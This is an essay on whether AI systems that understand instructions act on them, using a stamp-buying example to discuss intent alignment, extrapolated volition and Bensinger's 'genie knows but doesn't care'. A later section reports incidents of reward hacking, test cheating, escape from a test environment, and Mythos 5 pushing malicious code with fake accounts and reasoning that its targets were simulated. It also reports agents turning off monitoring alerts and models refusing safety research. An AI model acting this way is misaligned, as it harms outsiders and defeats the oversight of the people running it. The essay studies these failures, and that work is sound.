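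The doubt about writing in "humans" partly survives as well. A model of Anna that has "humans" where she thinks "us" may predict her wishes wrongly in new situations. But an AI that aims to serve her has a reason to correct the model, for instance by asking her. An AI that has adopted the wrong value has no such reason, because by its own standards nothing is wrong. (Even the best model may have gaps, since behaviour alone can't settle everything about a person's wishes.)

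People often support values they disagree with, though philgoetz is unsure whether a rational agent could. A vegetarian nurse may bring a patient roast beef, and Anna's human assistant may help her with stamps despite finding them dull. They have their own reasons for helping, such as kindness or pay. An AI would also need its own reason, and training would have to make that reason strong enough to hold when serving people conflicts with the AI's other goals.

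### Trying to do what a person wants

An AI of this kind fits alignment researcher Paul Christiano's definition of "intent alignment". In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he describes an intent-aligned AI as one that is "trying to do what you want it to do".

Christiano means this de dicto. Suppose Anna collects only Swiss stamps, but her AI believes she wants British ones and bids for some. On the de dicto reading, the AI meets the definition because it is trying to do whatever she wants, although it is mistaken about what that is. On the de re reading it fails, because it isn't trying to get the Swiss stamps she actually wants. Christiano would call this AI aligned, because he uses the word to describe an AI's motives, not its knowledge or ability. An aligned AI would also try to ask Anna questions as often as she would want it to, weighing the importance of a decision against the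 annoyance of being asked.

He says the definition is very imprecise, and that "what you want" is even harder to pin down than "trying". The definition also doesn't cover the AI's reasons, so an AI that helps Anna in exchange for something can satisfy it as well as one that shares her values. One objection is that the definition treats important problems, such as helping people understand their own values and protecting those values from manipulation, as matters of competence, which may make them seem less urgent.

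The definition also leaves open how the AI's goal identifies the person. "Anna gets what Anna wants" works well when she willingly hands the account over to Ben, because she then wants the AI to serve him. It works badly if her firm dismisses her and she wants to keep using the office AI. "My principal gets what my principal wants" handles the dismissal, but it brings back the incentive to change principals. It also contains "my", which causes the same problem as "me" if the planner passes the goal to the buyer word for word.

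## Whether an AI that understands an instruction will act on that understanding

Suppose Anna's AI knows that she wants about £60 worth of postage stamps and that she would be appalled to find her savings gone. Some people think that an AI clever enough to do serious damage would know this and therefore leave her savings alone. Others agree that it would know, but see no reason to assume that it would care about what she wants.

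### The argument from capability

The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), discusses stories in which an AI pursues a goal literally and ruins everything else. In one, an AI told to maintain the water level behind a dam floods a town. In another, an AI told to make people happy puts everyone on a dopamine drip. Pinker calls these stories "self-refuting" because they require people gifted enough to design an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to put it in charge of the universe without testing it. They also require an AI that can rewire human brains but makes elementary mistakes about what its users want.

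Pinker thinks that weighing conflicting goals is part of intelligence, rather than an extra feature that engineers might forget to add. He says the same of "the ability to interpret the intentions of a language user in context".

The AI researcher Richard Loosemore, in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, comes to a similar conclusion about an AI whose goal is to maximise human pleasure. If a person proposed forcibly rewiring everyone's brains to make them happy, most of us would think that person insane. Loosemore doesn't see why the same proposal from a machine should count as superintelligence. An AI that misread one instruction this badly would probably have misread many other things during its development, so it would never have become powerful.

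Their arguments combine into four premises:

1. An AI can cause a catastrophe only if it is very intelligent.
2. A very intelligent AI understands what people mean by their instructions.
3. An AI that understands what people mean acts on it.
4. An AI that tended to act against what people mean would give itself away during development, so its makers would correct it or it would never become powerful.

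The first three premises imply that any AI capable of a catastrophe would do what people meant. The fourth supports a similar conclusion even if the third is false, because it relies on testing and experience to weed out AIs that understand what people mean but ignore it.

Pinker doesn't state premise 3, and another part of his essay makes it hard for him to accept. He argues against the fear that clever machines will want to dominate us by saying that goals are separate from intelligence: "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." If so, an AI could be excellent at interpreting Anna and have no interest in pleasing her. His argument works better against a catastrophe caused by a simple misunderstanding. For other kinds he has to rely on premise 4, and he does point out that engineers develop technology step by step and test it before they use it.

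### Knowing and caring

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is known for replying that the genie knows, but doesn't care. He imagines someone who wishes for his values to be fulfilled and ends up in a heap of ashes. The wisher reasons that this can't have happened, because a superintelligent genie would have been smart enough to understand him and powerful enough to help, and nobody had built it to hate him. He overlooks the possibility that the genie understood him perfectly but had goals that didn't depend on what he meant. Bensinger therefore accepts premise 2 and rejects premise 3.

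Bensinger argues that it would be hard to fix this by giving the AI the goal of doing what people mean, because programmers would have to write that goal before they fully understand human values. He assumes that people will write a fairly simple "seed" AI, which then improves itself until it is superintelligent. The seed can't explain human values to the programmers because it doesn't understand them either. The superintelligence that develops from it will understand them, but it will already have the seed's goals, and if those are wrong, it has no reason to replace them.

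Telling the seed AI to adopt better values once it is clever enough to recognise them doesn't help either, because it would need a test of which values are better. The same programmers would have to write that test, and a small mistake in it could lead the AI to the wrong values.

Bensinger also gives a reason to doubt premise 4. A machine with false beliefs makes predictions that fail, so a process that rewards it for reasoning better is fairly easy to set up. Nothing comparable happens when its values are slightly wrong. An AI could therefore become steadily more capable while its goals stayed just as bad.

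Nick Bostrom makes a similar argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. An AI with the final goal of making us happy may well realise that its programmers never meant it to put electrodes in our brains, but its goal is still to make us happy, not to do what they meant. Their intentions matter to it only as a means. For example, it can pretend to share them, and so would pass the tests that Pinker relies on, until it is too powerful to stop.

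MIRI's technical agenda cites Bostrom and adds a comparison with evolution. People have learned that natural selection "intended" sex to be pleasurable only for the sake of reproduction, but they still use contraception. The comparison is imperfect, since natural selection has no intentions and can't tell anyone to stop, but it is a real case of understanding a purpose without adopting it.

A small calculation shows how little understanding can matter. Suppose the AI can buy 300 stamps with Anna's usual money or 10,000 with her savings. It thinks there is a 99% chance that she would approve of the first plan and a 1% chance that she would approve of the second. It scores each plan as follows:

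number of stamps + w × probability that Anna approves

Here w is the weight the AI gives to Anna's approval. If w is 0, the plans score 300 and 10,000, so the AI spends her savings, and it would do so even if it were certain she would object. If w is 5,000, the scores are 5,250 and 10,050, and the AI still spends her savings. It buys the 300 stamps only if w is more than about 9,900. Perfect knowledge of her wishes would lower that threshold only to 9,700. An AI can therefore care about what Anna wants and still act against it because it cares more about the task.

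### Loosemore's contradiction

Loosemore thinks the AI in these stories contradicts itself. It is intelligent enough to know that its reasoning can go wrong, its concepts are imprecise and its programmers make mistakes. Yet when they tell it that the dopamine drip is one of these mistakes, it goes ahead as if its conclusions couldn't be wrong. Loosemore calls this the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. He argues that a contradiction this large would make the AI unreliable in everything it did, so it would either fail long before it became dangerous or notice the problem and recommend its own redesign.

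Critics replied that the AI doesn't have to think it is infallible. It can believe the programmers when they say the plan isn't what they wanted, and even agree that a programming error produced its goal. It will still carry out the plan, because it uses that goal to choose between plans. Hay's stamp collecting device could be very uncertain about its predictions and still choose the packets it expects to lead to the most stamps.

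Loosemore and his critics have different ideas of what a goal is. Loosemore treats it as something like the phrase "make people happy", which the AI has to interpret. If people scream when the AI approaches them with a needle, that is evidence that it has misinterpreted the phrase. His critics treat the goal as whatever the program calculates, such as how closely people's brain chemistry matches a target, so screaming is no evidence that the AI has got the goal wrong. Loosemore's argument is reasonable for an AI that tries to follow a phrase, and his critics are right about one that maximises a fixed score.

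An AI can also have a good general understanding but judge outcomes by a fixed score that doesn't use it. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that learns from photographs to recognise smiling faces and then fills the galaxy with microscopic smileys. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard objected that an AI able to do this could surely tell a smiley from a human face. It probably could, but that wouldn't stop it from making smileys if the part that scores outcomes had learned only from photographs and rated both as smiles.

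Loosemore suggests adding code that makes the AI consult its programmers when its plans seem to conflict with their intentions. Yudkowsky had objected to a similar idea because an AI that maximises its programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains. Loosemore asks why it would do that without first checking whether they minded. This is a good answer if the code forbids the AI to act without permission, but Yudkowsky was discussing an AI that only maximises satisfaction, which would have no reason to ask first.

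Loosemore also proposes a different design, in which many small elements adjust to one another until they satisfy a large number of weak constraints as well as possible. No single statement of the goal could then ruin the outcome. He says this design has more in common with neural networks than with systems that reason from explicit statements. Today's language models are neural networks, and they take a lot of context into account when they interpret a request. If he is right, context should influence their actions as much as it influences their interpretations.

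### When understanding comes first

Bensinger's objection about timing assumes that people write an AI's goals before it understands them. With language models, much of the understanding comes first. Developers train a model to predict enormous amounts of text, which teaches it a lot about what people mean and want. Most of the training that shapes its conduct comes later and can use that understanding, for example by having the model judge whether an answer did what the user wanted. Developers can also use a model that isn't yet dangerous to help train its successor, even though a superintelligence can't help write the seed AI it grew from.

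This makes it easier to give an AI the right goal than Bensinger expected. It doesn't establish premise 3, because the later training may still reward something other than what people meant.

Matthew Barnett argues in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that MIRI's researchers should have become more optimistic about alignment. He says they used to think it was hard to specify a function that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would, and also hard to get an AI to care about maximising that function. Barnett thinks GPT-4 came close to solving the first problem, because it gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and generally did what people intended instead of what they had literally said.

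Barnett distinguishes this from an AI that merely understands human values. Such an AI might lie about them or say nothing, so nobody could use its knowledge. GPT-4's judgements are available to anyone who asks, and he expected that people would soon be able to ask a later model whether almost any outcome was good or bad. He explicitly doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about human values.

Yudkowsky answered that getting human values into an AI's model of the world is different from getting them into its preferences, and that MIRI had always been talking about preferences. His colleague Nate Soares recalled people saying that of course an AI could learn about human values by reading Wikipedia and watching some humans, and that the hard part was making it care about them. Bensinger conceded that he and Yudkowsky hadn't expected AI to become as good with language as GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early.

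Much of the disagreement was about what MIRI had originally claimed. Barnett agrees that its researchers never expected a superintelligence to misunderstand human values, and he later added a note at the top of his essay asking readers not to conclude that they had. But he quotes several passages in which they describe specifying goals as a serious problem in its own right. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the scene in Disney's *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse gets a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go, and the first difficulty he named was that the broom's goal left out other things Mickey cared about.

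These passages support Barnett's account of the history. But either side can quote MIRI's agenda, which says that writing out people's full intentions for a machine is implausible even for simple tasks, and also that an AI clever enough to work out those intentions might not pursue them. Yudkowsky later insisted that his burning-building story is not about an AI, but that didn't settle the matter either. One reader complained that this reading made the story much narrower than the parable people had enjoyed.

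A more technical reply to Barnett is that a function has to be more accurate when a more powerful AI maximises it, because a wider search is more likely to find something the function misjudges, such as the fraudulent stamp plan. Barnett points out that Yudkowsky's story requires only the judgements that "you would make", and that Yudkowsky has said he would settle for an AI that doesn't kill everyone. That is a fair answer to anyone who demands perfection, but we can't tell from GPT-4's sensible answers to ordinary questions how well it would judge the strange outcomes a wide search might find.

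About a year later, Barnett said he had worded the essay carelessly and restated his main point. He said that people who worried about AI around 2015 often imagined it would pursue a goal rigidly, even one given in English, such as making as many paperclips as possible, but that language models usually do what the user meant. This claim is about how models behave as well as what they understand, so it supports premise 3, at least as a description of what usually happens.

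Barnett also thinks that people misread Bensinger's slogan. In Barnett's reading, the genie cares only about the goal its programmers wrote and maximises exactly that goal, so it isn't disobeying its instructions. On that interpretation, the slogan assumes an AI with a hand-written goal, and for other kinds of AI it should be changed to "the genie might not care". This seems right. Bensinger showed that understanding doesn't guarantee good conduct, but this kind of argument can't establish how often a model that learned from human writing will understand what people want and still behave badly.

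### Shortcuts that models disown

An AI that understands an instruction sometimes doesn't act on that understanding when it is working for a score. In reward hacking, an AI gets a high score in a way that its designers didn't intend. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported examples in 2025, including one in which OpenAI's o3 had to write a faster program. Instead, o3 found the answer that the scoring software had already calculated and returned that. When METR asked o3 about its shortcuts, it answered that they weren't what the user had intended.

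This counts against premise 3, since o3 could tell what the user wanted and did something else. Training could cause this. If a model is rewarded whenever its program passes the tests, training reinforces whatever passes them, including tricks the model would condemn if asked. A stamp-buying AI trained to maximize the number of completed orders could learn to place orders it knew Anna would cancel.

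The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, according to a July 2026 post. In the same month, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and hacked into another company's systems. *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026), from the US think tank CNAS, says the models did this "just to cheat on a cybersecurity test". These cases are more serious than o3's shortcuts, but they count against premise 3 only if the models understood that they were breaking the rules. Finding that out requires comparing what a model does with what it says when asked.

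### An attack on a real project

AISI made this comparison after an incident in its own tests. In late July 2026, it asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. AISI had deliberately left the model's internet access on, and the model ran without the safeguards against cyberattacks that Anthropic includes in its general-release models. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations.

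In the worst run, the exercise's intended approaches failed. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 then mistook an unrelated software project on GitHub for part of the simulated network. It submitted malicious code to the project, and when the maintainer rejected the code, it created fake accounts to vouch for it. The maintainer refused again, and the run ended when time ran out. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says the attempt caused no real-world harm.

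The wrong assumption about the project counts against premise 2. Mythos 5 was one of the most capable models in the world, and it still misjudged what its task included. If that misjudgment had been the whole problem, better information should have solved it.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this for AISI in simulated versions of the exercise. According to the Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, they gave the model a standard summary of its work so far, then either let it continue or asked it whether going ahead with the attack would be harmful. In some versions, they edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person who had nothing to do with the exercise.

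Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The edited summaries didn't lower the rate of attacks. While working on the task, the model frequently concluded that its targets were part of the simulation, and gave invalid reasons. Similarly, Anna's assistant might agree before an auction that she would hate him to touch her savings, then persuade himself during it that the savings account was a practice account.

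Mythos 5 may have understood throughout that the people were real and attacked them anyway, which would contradict premise 3. Or it may have believed they were simulated, in which case the understanding it showed when asked wasn't available during the attack. That would be a problem for premise 2, which treats an AI's understanding as something it either has or lacks.

The direction of the model's mistakes suggests that the task influenced what it believed. If it had just been bad at telling simulations from reality, it should sometimes have given bad reasons for thinking its targets were real, but according to The Indian Express it never did. AISI describes this as evidence of motivated reasoning, in which a model's reasoning steps are biased towards conclusions that let it continue. This was more frequent in Mythos 5 than in less capable Anthropic models, so greater capability didn't protect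 against it and may have made excuses easier to find.

Motivated reasoning also makes an AI harder to supervise. Someone who reads its reasoning to check whether it means harm might see only what looks like an honest mistake about whether the situation is real. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in tests as important evidence even when the model describes the situation as a simulation in its reasoning. They found similar results in models from other developers, though the problems were particularly prominent in Mythos 5.

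### Warnings before and during the attack

Anthropic ran its own experiments by replaying the record of the worst run from different points. Infobae gives these results for Mythos 5:

| Point in the run | What the researchers added | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | nothing | it attacked in 83% of replays |
| Before the attack | a warning in its notes that real people could be harmed | it attacked in 13% of replays |
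| During the attack | nothing | it stopped in 2% of replays |
| During the attack | explicit evidence that it was dealing with real developers | it stopped in 5% of replays |

The early warning is some of the best evidence for premise 3 in either investigation. Once its own notes included a warning that people could get hurt, the model usually didn't attack. The later evidence had almost no effect. Anthropic calls this "momentum" and thinks the model had concluded from its notes on its progress that its approach was sound.

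AISI's edited summaries had no effect, but Anthropic's early warning had a large one. This may be because Anthropic put the warning in the model's own notes and warned that the model's actions could harm people, while AISI's summaries made clear who the target was. Neither experiment shows which part of the wording mattered.

Anna would be safest stating her limits before the AI starts. An AI that reads "never use my savings" before its first bid may well comply. If she objects after it has spent two hours pursuing a rare collection, it may already have found reasons to dismiss her objection. She would then need a way to stop it that doesn't depend on persuading it.

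Anthropic says Mythos 5 wasn't pursuing any aims of its own and stayed focused on the exercise throughout. In that respect it resembles Bensinger's genie, which cares too much about its assigned goal. But Mythos 5 received its task in words, not as a formula that ranked retrieving the data above everything else. Its training should have taught it the limits, yet it behaved as if the task outweighed them.

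The incident also bears on premise 4, the claim that development would expose an AI like this or keep it from becoming powerful. Mythos 5 had become powerful enough that Anthropic restricted it to selected organisations. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that approved US organisations had regained access by the end of June, before AISI's test. Anthropic called the use of fake accounts "a severe form of dishonesty" and had not seen it in any of its internal evaluations. Loosemore was therefore too optimistic in thinking that this kind of fault would keep an AI from becoming powerful. Pinker can fairly reply that a test did find the problem, though the test itself put outsiders at risk.

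### How common the problem is

These results don't show how often the behaviour occurs in everyday use. AISI chose a setting to bring out the model's full ability to attack, and it says the configurations it tested are not commercially available. It found no clear sign of similar activity outside tests. Anthropic says its systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately.

Some incidents can be explained more simply by false information that the model got from the people in charge. In September 2026, Anthropic reported on four incidents in which Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, although a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Claude's actions in these incidents are therefore weaker evidence against premise 3. Anthropic then searched a large collection of its records for similar cases. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million records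 for closer review by Claude, which found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

Souly, Kirk and colleagues, in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company. They found no confirmed case of sabotage. That fits premise 3, since a model that understood the work could have quietly damaged it. However, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to take part in some of the research. These models also understood a request and didn't carry it out, but a refusal is much easier to deal with than sabotage, because the user knows about it and can find someone else to do the work.

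Ordinary tasks can go wrong as well. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October that its agents had weakened and turned off alerts in an internal monitoring system during two internal coding tasks. OpenAI said it did not yet have a satisfying explanation. The agents may have misjudged what they were allowed to do, which would count against premise 2. Or they may have known that OpenAI wouldn't want this and done it anyway, which would count against premise 3.

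Kumari reports that in Anthropic's replays, three other models began the attack in between 0% and 13% of runs, compared with 83% for Mythos 5. Dir.bg's *AI модел продължил кибератака въпреки предупреждения за вреда на хора* adds that two newer models, Claude Opus 5.5 and an internal research model more capable than Mythos 5.1, were less inclined to continue once told that they were harming people. Mythos 5 did worse than both less capable models and a more capable one, so capability alone doesn't determine whether a model acts on what it understands.

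Anthropic and AISI disagree about the reason for the improvement. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) gives the two explanations as better training and greater awareness of being tested. If training is responsible, developers can make premise 3 more nearly true by improving it further, and Anna benefits whenever she uses a newer model. If the newer models behaved well because they suspected a test, the results are much weaker evidence of what they would do with her bank account in ordinary use.

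## Extrapolated volition and the levels of modelling below it

An AI that always acted on its understanding of Anna would still serve her badly if it understood too little. Its understanding of her wishes could range from knowing only the words of her request to working out what she would ask for if she were as well informed and as clever as the AI.

### Six levels of "do what I mean"

The phrase "do what I mean", or DWIM, comes from programming. Warren Teitelman wrote a program called DWIM to fix his own typos and spelling mistakes. According to *DWIM*, an entry in a dictionary of programmers' slang, the program suited his typing style so closely that it often mangled other people's typos.

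In AI safety, "do what I mean" means that an AI uses a model of the user's wishes and beliefs to carry out requests better. *Do-What-I-Mean hierarchy*, an entry on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, describes six levels of this, using a request to cure a patient's cancer as the example. The lower levels assume an AI that takes on one task at a time and shows people its plans before acting. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* adds that such tasks should be limited in space, time and effort.

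At the bottom level, the AI has no model of human intentions, so the user has to spot every problem with its plans. The user may have to veto a plan that removes a patient's cancer but also kills the patient. Anna would have to reject a plan to buy stamps with stolen cards, then a plan to borrow against her house, and so on until the AI proposed something acceptable.

The next level is called "Do What You Don't Know I Dislike". The AI knows roughly what people care about, so its plan for removing a tumour will include sealing the blood vessels it cuts. Given the stamp request, it would assume Anna wants to keep her savings and stay out of prison. It needs no information about her in particular, but it might still propose 300 copies of the same stamp.

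At the third level, "Do What You Know I Understood", the AI also models what the user believes. It compares what the user expects a plan to do with its own prediction, and reports any difference. Suppose Anna approves a £60 order from a dealer abroad. The AI expects import duty to add £25 and predicts that she hasn't thought of this, so it tells her before ordering. It doesn't have to know whether she would mind paying.

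"Do What I Know I Mean" requires the AI to have a model that predicts how people behave and shows what they prefer. An AI at this level could read a lot of online writing and infer that someone who asks for a cancer cure wants the patient to be healthy. Anna's human assistant works at this level, and an AI that did the same would infer from her albums and past orders that she wants about £60 worth of stamps and no duplicates.

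"Do What I Don't Know I Mean" goes beyond anything Anna has in mind. The AI notices that some further fact would change her decision. For example, if it knows that a dealer will halve his prices on Friday, it can predict that she would rather wait, even though she can't have meant "wait until Friday" when she typed the request.

The top level is extrapolated volition, where the AI does what the user, Anna, would have told it to do if she were as intelligent as the AI. To do this, it has to know how her tastes and values would develop with more knowledge and thought. It might buy the stamps she asked for, different stamps, or none.

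Moving up a level isn't always an improvement. Arbital warns that an AI that makes its own plans from a model of the user has a very complicated goal, which is harder to train and more likely to break. The danger may be smaller if the model only flags problems in plans that the AI made in some other way. An AI that can predict people accurately is also better placed to deceive them if something else goes wrong, and a detailed enough model of a person might itself be able to suffer. (A further risk is that users stop checking an AI that is nearly always right.)

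Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, calls for something like the fourth level, with a little of the fifth. It says Claude should interpret a request neither too literally nor too liberally, and consider the goal behind it and the standards the person may not think to mention. Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several words, while someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want new content. If Claude notices other bugs while fixing one, it should point them out but not necessarily fix them. An assistant following this advice would buy Anna's stamps and mention that one of her sets is a single stamp short.

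### Fred's boxes and the conditions for extrapolating

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, explains volition with the example of Fred, who must choose between two boxes and wants the one with a diamond in it. Fred guesses that the diamond is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. His decision is to take box A, but his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is to have box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

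Nobody can read a volition directly from a person's brain. An AI would need a procedure that takes its knowledge of Fred and of the world and returns an estimate of what he would want. Calling something a volition-extrapolating procedure doesn't make it one, as Yudkowsky illustrates with a procedure that replaces Fred with a potted plant and decodes the waving of its leaves. A proper procedure may change Fred only in certain ways. The paper asks what people would want under four conditions:

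- *If they knew more.* Fred learns which box holds the diamond.
- *If they thought faster.* Someone plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but after another week's thought would prefer a way that needs only three ropes and a teddy bear. This condition also covers thinking better.
- *If they were more the people they wished they were.* Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. In fact he hates Steve, though he believes that hatred is never a reason to kill. With less hatred he would be horrified by the plan, so killing Steve is not part of his volition.
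- *If they had grown up farther together.* People change their views by living and arguing with others, so the procedure should not extrapolate each person as if they sat alone in a padded cell.

The procedure should also count only the desires people would want counted, and it should be able to rewrite or replace itself if they would want that.

The paper uses three terms to describe how far an AI can rely on the result. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person today, and how firm the steps leading to it are. Spread is the range of answers that the AI can't narrow down, and muddle is self-contradiction. The examples about Anna are invented.

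| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Short distance | she would readily agree once she heard the explanation | she doesn't want a stamp that turns out to be forged |
| Medium distance | she would agree only after long study and argument | she would rather lend her rarest stamps to a museum than keep them at home |
| Long distance | she couldn't make sense of it today | any example would have to be incomprehensible |
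| Spread | several answers remain likely | next year she may collect Swiss stamps or Japanese ones |
| Muddle | she would object either way | she would complain about duplicates if the AI bought them and about a missed bargain if it didn't |

Long extrapolations are risky because errors accumulate. Suppose each step in the AI's reasoning about Anna's future views has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others. A conclusion that takes five steps is then right 77% of the time, and one that takes twenty steps is right 36% of the time.

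### One person's volition and humanity's

Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, extrapolates everyone's wishes and keeps only what they agree on. Yudkowsky says that wishes cohere when many people strongly share them, with little spread or muddle, and there is no strong disagreement. Unlike in a majority vote, a weak, muddled preference held by 60% of humanity could lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%.

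Preventing something also takes less agreement than bringing it about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will place enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks this may be a poor reason for an AI to fill people's lives with cheesecake but is probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. He began to doubt these rules before he finished the paper, because requiring wide agreement could make the programmers' first mistakes very hard to undo. If people's wishes prove too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should leave the question open and call a programmer, or shut down.

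CEV would give little guidance on Anna's albums. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* gives the example that nearly everyone might want not to be turned into paperclips, however far their volitions are extrapolated, but they might never agree on pizza toppings. The AI should then stop people from being turned into paperclips and not interfere with their choice of toppings. Similarly, humanity's extrapolated volition might rule out defrauding stamp dealers without favouring any particular number of stamps, so the AI has to extrapolate Anna's own volition to find out how many she wants.

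Yudkowsky considers giving each person an AI that follows their own extrapolated volition, but rejects this as a starting point because the programmers would have to decide permanently how these volitions interact and who counts as an individual. A collective could later decide to let individuals go their own way, but separate individuals could not return to a collective decision. Infants are also a hard case, because a six-month-old has no wish to become an ordinary adult. An AI that extrapolated only the infant's wishes might turn the child into something that never became recognisably human.

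Yudkowsky concedes that the collective version is also dangerous, because if four-fifths of humanity were selfish even after extrapolation, they might vote to exclude everyone else. He suggests a "Last Judge", a person who looks at the predicted outcome and can only approve it or stop the process. Arbital describes a more elaborate check, in which the project's contributors also get a yes-or-no vote, based on their extrapolated wishes. If they reject the result, the AI repeats the extrapolation without the parts of people's wishes that would ignore everyone else if given unchecked power.

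Arbital doesn't recommend CEV for a first attempt at a very powerful AI. Even phrases like "know more" need interpreting, so designers might first have to build an AI at the "Do What I Know I Mean" level and then tell it to carry out CEV. CEV, the highest level of the hierarchy, would then depend on the AI understanding an instruction, as in the stamp example.

### Two simpler proposals

In *Alignment*, Oleg Trott proposes telling a very capable language model, in plain English, to do what some person X would have wanted it to do after thinking about it carefully for a while. The person who builds the AI chooses X. Only the wishes of X before the AI became superhuman count, so the AI can't make its task easier by manipulating X afterwards. Trott expects an AI to understand the intended meaning better as it becomes smarter.

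One commenter pointed out that Trott had reinvented CEV for a single person. Trott's proposal therefore faces many of the same difficulties, including whether X's extrapolated wishes are well defined. Another commenter objected that the wording has many reasonable-looking interpretations, some of which would let the AI kill everyone. Someone replied that no correct interpretation need allow this, and the objector answered that an AI that wanted to kill everyone would pick one that did. That is true, but such an AI would be dangerous whatever its instructions were.

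The result also depends on how long "a while" is. If X is Anna, ten minutes' thought would probably give her a budget and a list of missing stamps, but after a year's thought she might have given up collecting. Trott doesn't specify which of these the AI should act on.

Wheatley (2017), in *Would this be a solution to the problem of literal-Genie omniscient AIs?*, suggests that the stamp-collecting AI in Robert Miles's videos should score a plan by how well the person instructing it would have reacted if they had heard the plan when they gave the instruction. Anna would have been appalled to hear about a virus, so that plan gets a low score.

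The timing of Wheatley's test means that nothing that happens to Anna after she speaks can improve a plan's score. This avoids the flaw in Yudkowsky's Outcome Pump, whose regret button is useless to someone who dies before pressing it. The test also takes much less extrapolation than CEV, since the AI only has to imagine Anna as she was, knowing one more thing.

Wheatley expects the objection that Miles's collector has a perfect model of reality and real AIs don't. He replies that an imperfect model is enough both to cause the harm Miles describes and to try to predict what someone would have wanted. He suggests that an AI could learn what people approve of by telling them stories it has made up and finding out which endings they consider happy.

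A more serious problem is that Wheatley calls his test a precondition but words it as a reward function. A precondition would rule out the plans Anna dislikes, whereas a reward function makes the AI look for the plan she would most enjoy hearing about, which may merely sound good. Suppose she would give 6 out of 10 to buying 300 ordinary stamps, and 9 to getting ten rare ones for the same money, but the AI can get the rare stamps only by lying to an elderly dealer. The AI will choose the rare stamps if its description of the plan leaves out the lie, even though Anna might give the plan a 2 if she knew about it.

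The test therefore depends on how completely the AI describes its plan, and nobody could listen to a complete description of a year's internet traffic. It also protects only people the speaker cares about, because a thief would be happy to hear a plan for robbing the dealer. The test would be safer as a veto, where the AI describes the effects Anna would care about and chooses among the acceptable plans by some other standard.

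### Budgets, forgeries and giving up stamps

Extrapolation easily fills in Anna's unstated budget. If asked how much she wanted to spend, she would say about £60 and agree that this was what she had meant.

Extrapolation is also useful when Anna has a false belief. In the discussion of *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, Yudkowsky considers a person who wants water but is about to drink a glass of bleach. An accurate model predicts that they will drink the bleach. To find out what to give them, the AI has to separate what they value from what they believe, replace their beliefs with its own more accurate ones, and rerun the model of their decision.

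The same procedure works for a stamp. Let a be an action and s a possible outcome, and let U(s) be how much Anna values that outcome. Her decision is the action that makes the first sum largest, and her volition is the one that makes the second sum largest:

decision: Σ P_Anna(s | a) × U(s)

volition: Σ P_AI(s | a) × U(s)

P_Anna and P_AI are the probabilities that Anna and the AI assign to the outcomes. Suppose a dealer offers Anna a rare stamp for £60. The stamp is worth £200 to her if it is genuine and nothing if it is forged. She thinks there is a 90% chance that it is genuine, so buying it looks worth 0.9 × 200 − 60, or £120. The AI has seen the same stamp in a list of known forgeries and puts the chance at 5%, which makes buying it worth −£50. Anna decides to buy the stamp, but her volition is not to buy it.

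These sums cover only the condition that Anna knew more. Under the other conditions, U itself may change. Suppose the AI predicts that after a year of honest reflection, Anna would realise she collects stamps only because her father did, and would rather spend the money visiting her sister. She has no false belief about stamps for the AI to correct. If it cancels her stamp order and books a train ticket, she can fairly accuse it of paternalism, that is, of overriding an adult's choices for her own good.

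Yudkowsky accepts this charge when one person extrapolates another. He thinks a helpful human should not go beyond what a friend would readily agree to, because people are bad at extrapolating and too inclined to meddle in each other's lives. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept his decision. Yudkowsky makes an exception for very powerful genies. He thinks giving Fred a genie that explains why his wish is dangerous, then grants it anyway when he insists, is hardly better than murder. Only £60 is at stake in Anna's case, so the rule for friends suits her AI better.

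A defender of extrapolation could reply that Anna also wants to run her own life. If a wiser Anna would still want the AI to follow her present instructions about her hobby, her extrapolated volition is that the AI should buy the stamps. This is a good answer in principle, but the AI has to estimate what the wiser Anna would want, and Anna can't check the estimate. An AI with a mistaken model could override her and treat her protests as further proof that she needed correcting.

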